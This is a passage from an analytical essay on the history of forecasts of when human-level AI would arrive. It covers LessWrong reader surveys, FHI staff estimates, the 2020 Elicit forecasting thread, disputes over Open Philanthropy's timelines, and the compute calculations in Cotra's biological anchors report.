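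The 2014 results allow a rough estimate of how many people the medians leave out. That year, 326 people gave no date for the Singularity, while 109 skipped the question about global warming. The difference of 217 suggests that about 14% of respondents objected specifically to the Singularity question. About a fifth of everyone who took the survey chose 2150 or later, and adding those 217 people raises the share to about a third.

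### Eight curves at FHI

People who studied the future professionally gave much earlier dates. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves of the cumulative probability of AGI over time, without seeing one another's. The eight medians, including Ord's own of 2034, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so none was more than 62 years away.

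Ord published the medians from his records on December 22, 2025, in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He was replying to Yudkowsky's criticism of "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists at Oxford, and thought that the dates had "held up well". His figures call for some caution, because nobody else can check them and by 2025 people could be proud of having forecast an early date in 2017. Ord said the participants included many well-known staff, but not Bostrom. He did not publish the curves, so we do not know how much probability the participants gave to a wait of more than a century.

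Eight people are also too few to show that nobody at FHI agreed with Hanson. If a quarter of the staff had put their medians more than a century away, a random group of eight would have included none of them about 10% of the time. The exercise is better evidence that FHI's staff tended to give earlier dates than LessWrong's readers. Seven of the eight medians were earlier than 2060, the readers' lower quartile in 2014. If eight readers were picked at random from those who gave a year, at least seven would have answers that early only about once in 2,600 tries.

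### Why the specialists gave earlier dates

The exercise took place a year after the last of these reader surveys, when several AI-safety researchers were arguing for short timelines. But specialists also gave earlier dates than readers in years when both groups answered.

| Year | Specialists | Event they dated | Specialists' median | Readers' median for the Singularity | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
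| 2009 | 21 attendees of an AGI conference | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 | 2067 | 27 |
| 2011 | 35 attendees of FHI's conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 2080 | 30 |
| 2016–17 | 8 members of FHI's staff | AGI | 2034 | 2080 | 46 |

The 2009 figure for specialists comes from AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. To pass a Turing test, a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding, attendees changed their dates by only a few years, so they did not think money was the main obstacle. For 2011, AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* gives quartiles of 2040 and 2080, so three-quarters of attendees at that conference gave a date no later than the typical LessWrong reader's that year.

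Selection probably explains part of the gap, since someone who thinks AI is centuries away has little reason to take a job preparing for it. Early dates were also common among other people with a strong interest in the subject. AI Impacts lists interviews from 2011 and 2012 with 37 people, most of them AI researchers, whose median date was 2035. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes an informal online poll from 2007 by the futurist Bruce Klein. About half of the 888 respondents, whom he called friends, expected AI to surpass human intelligence before 2050. By contrast, 26 people in technology polled in 2005 gave a median of 2085.

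The specialists may also have known more. Only 42 of the 1,503 people in the 2014 LessWrong survey worked in AI, more than a third were students, and the median age was 26. But technical knowledge can't fully explain the difference, because the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had at least as much as FHI's staff. The researchers' typical forecast was 40 years until HLMI, compared with 17 years until AGI at FHI. Separating selection from what people learned on the job would require knowing what FHI's staff believed before they joined.

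The largest part of the gap may come from asking about different events. The 2016 LessWrong survey also asked when automation would make it hard for most people in the respondent's country to find work. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports a median of 2050 from 1,048 answers, 30 years before the same survey's median for the Singularity. The 2050 median is 34 years after the survey, close to the researchers' 40 years for HLMI. Mass unemployment could come before human-level AI, so the two events are not equivalent. Still, LessWrong readers do not look unusually skeptical about machines when asked about something more concrete than the Singularity.

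The forecasts by LessWrong readers and FHI's staff are 46 years apart, but they are for different events. If the Singularity comes 30 years after AI that can do people's work, that delay explains 30 of the 46 years. The most cited AI researchers had suggested a similar delay in 2013.

The same correction puts the late answers only slightly more than a century away. A reader who put the Singularity in 2150 would put human-level AI around 2120, which was 106 years away in 2014 and 109 in 2011. Readers who used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of human-level AI would need no correction. So probably about a quarter of the LessWrong readers who gave a year had a very long timeline, although none of the eight curves at FHI showed one.

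### The 2020 forecasting thread

In August 2020, two months after the release of GPT-3, LessWrong users and Ought, a nonprofit that built software for reasoning about forecasts, started *Forecasting Thread* (2020). Fourteen people used Ought's tool, Elicit, to draw probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047 and a most likely date of November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to some time after 2100, more than 80 years away.

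The thread's combined median was 27 years away, compared with 64 years in the 2016 survey. This does not show that the community's timelines had halved, because the thread had only fourteen volunteers and did not ask about the Singularity. Its participants also forecast different events. Some forecast a single system that could see, talk, act and reason, one forecast the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and another forecast transformative AI because he did not know what the others meant by AGI.

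One forecaster used an outside view much simpler than Hanson's. He started from the rule that, with 50% probability, something will last twice as long as it already has. Counting from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, people had been waiting 64 years by 2020. If AGI is certain to come eventually, the rule gives:

chance of still waiting after t more years = 64/(64 + t)

The rule gives a median wait of another 64 years, with a 50% chance that the wait is between 21 and 192 years and a 39% chance (64/164) that it is more than a century. The rule doesn't need an estimate of how far AI has come, which was the weakest part of Hanson's data, but it also leaves out everything anyone knows about AI. The forecaster combined the rule with a more detailed view, in which AGI would probably arrive between 2028 and 2045 if existing machine-learning methods were enough.

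His forecast influenced at least one other participant. Ethan Perez had given a median of 2046, and someone at Ought combined Perez's forecast with the outside view, giving the latter 60% of the weight. Perez said the result represented his beliefs better, although its median was earlier, 2040. The combined forecast put 15% on AGI arriving after 2100 or never, while the outside view alone would have put 44% after 2100.

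Some of the probability after 2100 also did not reflect the difficulty of building AI. Ben Pace, one of the organizers, first gave a 30% chance that humanity would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI unilaterally, and would then take as long as it needed to make AGI safe. After another user called this very optimistic, he lowered the figure to 15% and widened it to cover the collapse of civilization and other catastrophes. Hanson expected a long wait because the work was hard, so these forecasts support his view less than their late dates suggest.

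A commenter on the summary cited a much later forecast from Metaculus, a website where users make and combine predictions. Its median for the start of transformative economic growth jumped in about a week from 2093 to 2189, which was 169 years away. That is a very long timeline, but the forecast was about economic growth rather than AI itself, and its median was too unstable to represent a settled opinion.

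## What AI-safety researchers and funders wrote before 2020

Polls show how many people gave late dates but seldom why. We need to read what people wrote under their own names to find their reasons and any reply to Hanson. Some of these statements date from the time, but others are recollections from the 2020s. The recollections are weaker evidence of what anyone believed in 2013 or 2017, because by the 2020s people already knew how fast AI had improved.

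### A disagreement inside MIRI in 2013

The most detailed early exchange is in the comments on *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*, a January 2013 LessWrong post by the user ahartell. Commenters were discussing how soon technology might revive a frozen patient, and one asked Carl Shulman, then a researcher at MIRI, for his date. Shulman put his median for AI that can do almost anything a human can "near the end of the century", assuming no catastrophe stopped progress. When Yudkowsky asked him in person for a year, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083, then 70 years away.

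Shulman reasoned that sixty years of AI progress had depended on better hardware and software, and that hardware would probably improve much more slowly once chip parts neared the size of atoms. Large innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation did not seem to be coming much faster. He also expected little early help from biology. Even if scientists could engineer more intelligent children within 10 to 20 years, parents would take another decade to adopt the method, and the children would need 20 more years to reach their productive prime.

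Shulman also cited Hanson's progress estimate, five months after Hanson published it, and added that nobody had yet applied it to the fields making the most progress. So at least one researcher at MIRI gave Hanson's argument some weight, though only as one consideration among several, and his own median was 70 years. If the chance of success were the same every year, that median would imply a 37% chance of waiting more than a century. Shulman gave no probability for a wait that long and called his estimate unstable.

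Yudkowsky found Shulman's median of 2100 "enormously optimistic". He did not think ninety more years was a reasonable median, and he called Shulman the first "halfway-sane person" he had ever heard give that date. Hanson, his old debating partner, had published a longer estimate the previous August, but Yudkowsky may have missed it, not read it as a median, or not counted it. In any case, a median of 2100 was rare enough among the people he talked to that it surprised him.

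He then listed what he would have to believe if AGI did not arrive until 2120 and there had been no great catastrophe. Moore's law would have nearly stopped within 10 to 20 years, academic AI would have stagnated, and the machine learning that traders use would have leveled off or never generalized. Nanotechnology would have disappointed its supporters, and the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg would have been wrong about almost everything concerning emulation. Shulman answered that some of this was quite likely. Chip features were due to reach atomic size in about that time, and Sandberg's own simulation of when emulation would arrive gave a wide range of dates centered on about 2075. He also asked Yudkowsky a version of Hanson's question: how much of the remaining distance had the field covered from 1992 to 2002, and from 2002 to 2012?

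Their disagreement depends largely on whether the routes to AI can fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 50% chance of success by 2120. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%, so a very long wait is very unlikely. If all five need the same missing understanding of how minds work, the chance could be close to 50%. Shulman described one such connection when he wrote that the difficulty of modeling a brain well enough to emulate it is correlated with the difficulty of AI.

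Another commenter was puzzled that MIRI's researchers had not reached a consensus long before. Yudkowsky said he had not heard Shulman's number until then, but Shulman said they had discussed similar timelines the previous year.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews in 2016

In his 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser noted that experts did not widely agree that high-level machine intelligence was at least a century away. He thought surveys and hardware trends pointed "only weakly" to its arrival this century. The two were also not independent, since many of the experts had probably seen the hardware extrapolations of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

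He also suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to guess 10 to 50 years. Ten years feels like the earliest defensible answer when nobody knows how to build it, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless one has a specific obstacle in mind. By his reading of the published forecasts, the median had moved back by about one year per calendar year, as this habit would predict. If he was right, forecasters avoided very late dates partly because such dates sound too confident, so the shortage of them is weaker evidence about when AI will arrive than it seems. The same habit would also make very early forecasts less common.

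Karnofsky's figure, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, came from the same investigation. He said the technical advisers he had talked to most were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends early in their careers. He warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers and that relying too heavily on their thinking was risky. An older or more skeptical group might have given him a lower number.

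### The turn to short timelines in 2017

As early as 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In the two years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, short timelines became much more common among people who worked on AI safety.

The statements from the time describe a fairly small change in timelines. In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that, judging by his actions, he seemed to be planning for a period of 8 to 40 years, partly because he could do little in less than eight. In 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff had reassessed their timelines, and that its researchers on average thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Collectively, they still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by then.

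Later recollections are more dramatic. In a December 2025 comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". He remembered a couple of leading AI-safety researchers arguing for five-year timelines, while many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. He thought the first group had been insightful about the importance of scaling up existing methods but had predicted AGI far too early. He also thought his own timelines at the time had been wrong, but did not say what they were.

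Even a few years later, people disagreed about how common short timelines had been. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, remembered that a few years earlier many effective altruists had thought short timelines more likely than not. Some had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. He warned that he might be exaggerating, and thought the community's estimates had lengthened since. Another person from the same circles replied that this mostly did not match his experience, and that most people he could think of still held roughly the views they had in 2017.

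Ray Arnold's *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* (2018) is a better record of one person's change of mind. The LessWrong post summarized his own views and those of the AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch. In 2016 Arnold would have said that AGI was 25 to 100 years away. By early 2018, ten years seemed plausible to him, twenty "quite possible" and thirty "quite likely". A DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen had impressed him, and so, later, had AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger than AlphaGo and simpler in design.

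Arnold admitted that an embarrassing share of his "ten to twenty years" estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that they were all copying one another. A commenter objected that the main breakthroughs dated from 2015 and early 2016, and that nothing since then clearly contradicted the idea of another temporary boom that would end once researchers had made the easy discoveries. Arnold replied that he should probably walk back his claim somewhat. Critch was less tentative, and told people with three years of comfortable savings to quit their jobs and study AI full-time.

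### Yudkowsky's essay and his bet

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone would agree it was near. He was answering people who said, as Hanson also did, that AI was too far away for useful safety work.

Yudkowsky argued from history that inventions often look distant even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky wrote that "fifty years" often just means the speaker can't see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels much the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. He added that researchers judge the difficulty of AI by their current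 tools, even though students will soon be able to do in a week what experts can barely do now.

Yudkowsky also described questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two ventured answers. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking any, and the other named 80–90% accuracy on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists' confidence that AGI was far off did not come from any model of future progress.

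The essay is a good argument against trusting a feeling that AI is far away. It does not show that AI is near, and Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he wrote that people had also been saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier. His examples are inventions that arrived soon after someone doubted them, and he did not count the ones that took as long as the doubters expected. The charge of having no model applies less to Hanson, who had published a method and the answers behind it. But the point about improving tools challenges Hanson's assumption of a constant pace.

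Readers sometimes infer Yudkowsky's own timeline from a bet he made in January 2017 with Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, but the bet is poor evidence that his median was 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. These look like even odds, but the payment is also a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. Someone who wanted to borrow at that rate could accept the bet without fearing AI.

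### Short estimates in private

Several people reported that those with the shortest timelines did not want to publish them. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior AI advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared outsiders would hear that AI was important to get into and miss that it was dangerous.

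In December 2019, a colleague of Arnold's wrote on LessWrong that many well-informed people explicitly advised against sharing information about timelines, and he named Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and FHI as places he had in mind. He compared the community to a herd running from a jaguar that only the leaders claim to have seen. Following the leaders can be sensible, but nobody in the herd can then check whether there is a jaguar. Others replied that MIRI and Yudkowsky had publicly stated their views several times.

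Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a harsher version of this criticism in her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that predictions of early AGI attract money and attention, and that secrecy about the reasoning behind them keeps outsiders from testing it. If she was right, short forecasts deserve less trust, but human-level AI could still be fifty years away rather than centuries.

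Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes kept quiet for a different reason. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, recalled asking someone on Open Philanthropy's staff for an opinion. The person declined, fearing that grantees would adapt their beliefs to the funder's.

If these groups kept their shortest estimates private, the public record makes their timelines look longer than they were. People with very long timelines didn't have the same reason for secrecy, so secrecy about short timelines can't explain why the record contains so few median estimates of more than a century.

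### Other medians beyond a century

Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing risks of extreme suffering, came closest among AI-safety writers to defending Hanson's position. His *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) disputed the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance at no more than 1–2%. He cited Hanson's estimate as evidence that the current rate of progress was far too slow. He also argued that if AGI were near, breakthroughs comparable to AlphaGo should come all the time, but he had seen none in the more than two years since its match.

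Baumann also argued against the view that ignorance about the future justifies a 10% chance. He pointed out that someone who gave 10% to every dramatic event they knew little about, such as advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe or a financial collapse, would be nearly certain that at least one would happen within ten years. That is a fair objection to using 10% as a default, but Karnofsky's 10% covered twenty years, and he based it partly on recent progress in machine learning.

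Baumann gave no median, and one cannot be calculated from his 1–2% alone. The median wait would be about 340 to 690 years if the yearly chance stayed constant, but only about 50 to 60 years if it doubled every ten years. He accepted that growing interest might speed up progress but doubted that it could do so by orders of magnitude, partly because talented researchers are hard to find. So he may have had a very long timeline, but he did not say so in the post.

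On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions that he promised to review every year until January 1, 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He gave the label "not in my lifetime" to a robot that understands its own existence and that of humans as a six-year-old does. The label means only "after 2050", so someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 could have agreed with the whole list.

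Brooks gave a median date in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), for which the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI by what year there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, but only Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford attach their names to their dates. Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200, which was 182 years away. Of the sixteen anonymous answers, three were 150, 150 and 170 years away, and three more were exactly 100 years away. The mean of all eighteen was 2099.

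Four of the eighteen people, or 22%, therefore had a very long timeline, so Hanson was not alone. Ford chose this small group himself, but the figure is not far from the 15% that the 2016 survey suggests for AI researchers generally. Brooks, who had spent his career building robots, gave a later date than the median of about 2150 that Hanson gave after GPT-3 appeared.

Earlier AI researchers mentioned centuries too, but usually as one end of a very wide range. In a companion review of past forecasts, Muehlhauser found that John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, had said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years" and required conceptual breakthroughs. By 1981 Marvin Minsky was quoting McCarthy's range as four to 400 years. The median of McCarthy's original range is 50 years if each doubling of the wait is equally likely, and about 250 if each year is. His remark is consistent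 with either assumption, and he probably meant that nobody knew.

Even some famous short forecasts allowed for a long wait. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years if it came within the next 100. He considered that condition "odds on", meaning more likely than not, so he may have left a substantial chance of more than a century. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the failed predictions of the 1960s. About 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Many AI researchers between those periods may have expected a very long wait, but they recorded no numerical forecasts.

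Other skeptics in the rationalist community also gave no date beyond a century. Sarah Constantin, who analyzed trends in AI performance, replied to Yudkowsky's essay that she thought AI was probably farther away than he did. She thought that progress had been fairly linear and that machines still couldn't understand concepts or reason about them. Arnold considered hers the strongest argument that AGI was not imminent, which is a much weaker claim than that it was at least a century away.

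Some members later recalled that their estimates had been much longer than they are now. One machine-learning researcher recalled on LessWrong that he had once put most of his probability 60 to 90 years ahead. He based that range, which still fell short of a century, on how long it might take to emulate a brain. After AlphaGo he shortened it to 40 to 60 years, and after the language model GPT-2 to 15 to 30 years.

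| Forecast made in | Who | Estimate | Years to the median | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | 17 | From the time |
| 2013 | Shulman | Median of 2083 | 70 | From the time |
| 2016 | Muehlhauser | 70% interval of 10–120 years | Not given | From the time |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% within 20 years, for transformative AI | Not given | From the time |
| 2017 | A couple of AI-safety researchers | About 5 years | About 5 | MacAskill's memory in 2025 |
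| 2017 | Advisers to people at Open Philanthropy | 10–20 years | 10–20 | MacAskill's memory in 2025 |
| 2017 | Ord | Median of 2034 | 17 | His own records, published in 2025 |
| 2018 | Arnold | 20 years "quite possible", 30 "quite likely" | Probably 20–30 | From the time |
| 2018 | Baumann | At most 1–2% within 10 years | Not given | From the time |
| 2018 | Brooks | 50% by 2200 | 182 | From the time |

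No AI-safety researcher or funder in the table gave a median of more than a century. Brooks did, but he was an AI researcher outside AI-safety circles. Hanson himself, who had a post at FHI, is the only clear example inside them.

### Whether anyone acted on long timelines

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that if he came to share Shulman's median, he would put almost all his current time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and would write more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He might keep working on AI safety because he was good at it, but mainly for the benefit of his successors. The difference between a few decades and 70 years was thus large enough to change his work, although Shulman, who held the longer view, still worked at MIRI.

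One can expect human-level AI to be far off and still reject Hanson's advice to postpone most safety work, because that work may itself take a long time. A reader of Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay doubted that anyone would work out how to give AI the right values within 50 years. He wrote that serious effort would therefore make sense now, even if we knew that superhuman AI was at least another 100 years away.

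A funder's behavior is weaker evidence of its forecast, because a grant can do more good if AI arrives soon. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance that AI arrives within 20 years, a 40% chance that it arrives in 20 to 100 years, and a 50% chance that it takes longer. Suppose a grant today does ten units of good in the first case, one in the second, and a tenth of a unit in the third, because later generations will have plenty of time. The expected good is then 1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.45 units, and 69% of it comes from the 10% chance of an early arrival. This funder would therefore spend mainly on preparing for AI within 20 years, even though its median forecast is a century.

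A funder who took Hanson's timeline seriously could therefore have a budget much like that of a funder who ignored it. The clearest sign of taking it seriously would be money set aside for later, or grants meant to be useful only after many decades. Open Philanthropy's later defenders mentioned neither.

### The 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

On December 20, 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford of having bad timelines that controlled funding. He wrote that the organization's position as late as 2020 centered on Ajeya Cotra's report, which had a median 30 years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with the report generally wanted longer timelines. He also blamed the organization for promoting low estimates of the chance that AI would ruin humanity.

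He asked for evidence that people with median AGI timelines under 30 years, or with higher estimates of ruin, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Evidence that Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted their views would also count. Tolerance of internal dissent would not be enough, nor would a public statement that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a statement to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink as early as next week.

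Ord answered the charge against Oxford with his records of the 2017 exercise at FHI, in which the middle estimate was 17 years. MacAskill separately remembered Ord's own median from that year as 15 years, and had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. These replies show that short timelines were common among people close to the funder, but not that those people decided where the money went, which was what Yudkowsky had asked.

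In the same discussion, the former CHAI researcher agreed that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years to AGI and a 10% chance of ruin. He did not think this view had much effect on grants for technical research, because people almost always want to act on the possibility that AGI arrives early, when they have more influence. In his view, Open Philanthropy had seen a "non-trivial chance" of AGI within two decades and had put a lot of effort into that possibility, at a time when the vast majority of people thought AGI was a long way off. Another participant likewise recalled that decisions depended strongly on whether a grant looked good if timelines were under 30 years or the risk of ruin was above 10%.

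Yudkowsky doubted that the median was harmless. He argued that a funder who says AI is probably many years away but pays for some research just in case will tend to get papers that do more harm than good. Grant totals can't settle that claim, because it is about the quality of the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked at FHI, thought Yudkowsky overstated the case but was right about the direction in which others' beliefs had differed from his. Cotton-Barratt saw Open Philanthropy's reports as honest attempts to reason in public, not as an official line.

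Most of this evidence is recollection, and several participants were defending their own past judgment or their colleagues'. The main document from the time, Karnofsky's 2016 post, bases the case for funding AI safety on the chance of an early arrival, which fits the defenders' account of the organization's reasons. The post does not show how much the longer median influenced particular grants afterward.

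The two sides disagreed about whether the funding reflected a median AGI timeline of about 15 years or one of 30 or more. Neither suggested that anyone at Open Philanthropy had expected AGI to take centuries. One reader did ask Ord whether he had put a large probability on AGI taking 100 or 200 years, since he had given a high estimate of the existential risk from climate change. Another reader replied with Ord's published risk figures, but no one answered the question about AGI timelines.

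## Cotra's 2020 report and other forecasting models

Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy centered on a draft report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wrote most of it before July 2020 and released it that September. Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. She defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. To make the calculation possible, she considered only one route, in which a developer trains a single large model and people run copies of it throughout the economy.

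In the 1990s, Kurzweil and others had already based forecasts on estimates of the brain's computing power, asking when an equally powerful computer would cost about $1,000. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said that these forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030. She thought that was too early, because someone who owns a computer as powerful as a brain still has to find the program to run on it. Her report added the computation needed to find that program by training.

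### The computation needed with 2020 methods

Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation a brain does. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes a signal about once a second. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 10 floating-point operations (FLOP), the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. The model could do without some human abilities, which would lower the requirement, but human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, which would raise it.

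This is the cost of running the model. To train it, a developer has to run it on a vast number of examples:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds are subjective, meaning they measure how long a person would need to take in the same material. The number of examples depends on the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cotra estimated from earlier training runs that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.

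Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed it would need about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which is less than a mouse's brain, and that each training example would be an hour of play. Training would then take about 65 billion examples and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. She was therefore not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

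The length of an example was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She called it the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, a second may be enough. But Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years. If training has to do the same, each example could be a year long. However, developers might find shortcuts, such as having people reward each sensible step instead of waiting for the final result. She therefore made three versions of the estimate, with typical examples of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

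She set three other biological anchors beside these and gave each a weight, her probability that it came closest to the true requirement.

| Anchor | What it starts from | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Short-horizon network | A model ten times the brain's size, with examples of about 32 seconds | 20% | 10³¹ |
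| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with examples lasting years | 10% | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon network | A model ten times the brain's size, with examples of about 9 hours | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long-horizon network | A model ten times the brain's size, with examples of about a year | 15% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
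| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% | No estimate |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because machines learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She still found the anchor implausible. DeepMind had spent around $1 million on about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. If a little more than that could transform the economy, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore lowered the probability she assigned to all amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸.

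For the evolution anchor, Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave only a 10% probability that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough to train transformative AI. She estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. She thought a probability near 25% was defensible, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

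### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then estimated how fast the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognize objects in photographs. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less training computation than the 2012 program AlexNet to do equally well, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress toward transformative AI, because nobody could yet train such a model and measure the savings directly. She assumed the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and the total saving would level off at a factor of between 100 and 100,000.

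For the other side of the comparison, Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could buy. She assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that a dollar would then buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP. Spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy, a limit she based on what governments had spent on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

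We can work through the calculation for the short-horizon anchor if we ignore the gradual leveling off. In 2025 a developer can afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2035 a dollar buys 16 times as much computation and the budget has grown to $32 billion, so the developer can afford about 2 × 10²⁹. The requirement starts at 10³¹ in 2020 and halves every three years, reaching about 3 × 10²⁹ in 2035. A year later the developer can afford nearly 4 × 10²⁹ and needs only 2.5 × 10²⁹, so if the short-horizon anchor is right, the chance of transformative AI passes 50% in about 2036.

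For each year, Cotra compared the computation a developer could afford with her weighted distribution of requirements. The share of the distribution below that amount is the probability that the developer could afford to train a transformative model. The research group Epoch AI summarized the result in 2022 as about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080, 60 years after the report, the latest.

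These dates are forecasts of when the computation would become affordable. Cotra wrote that AI itself might come later, because developers might lack the data or need years to make such a model reliable. It might also come earlier, if they found a cheaper route, such as many specialized programs that together transform the economy. She guessed that these possibilities roughly canceled out near the median.

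### How much probability remained after 2100

Cotra's report gave a 22% probability that transformative AI would arrive after 2100 or never. Ten of those percentage points come from her assumption, which she described as somewhat conservative, that there would be no transformative AI this century if none of the anchors was high enough. The other 12 come from the upper ends of the anchors' distributions.

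The six anchors put little probability on dates after 2100 because affordable computation grows so much by then. At the lowest price Cotra assumed for computation, 1% of a US economy that has grown by 3% a year buys about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP in 2100. By then, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to repeat evolution, the most wasteful method she considered, from 10⁴¹ FLOP to about 10³⁶, so a developer could just about afford it. Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that the most extreme milestones in the report would probably become affordable this century. Epoch AI likewise called the single-model route unusually brute-force, and thought its date could serve as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI would arrive.

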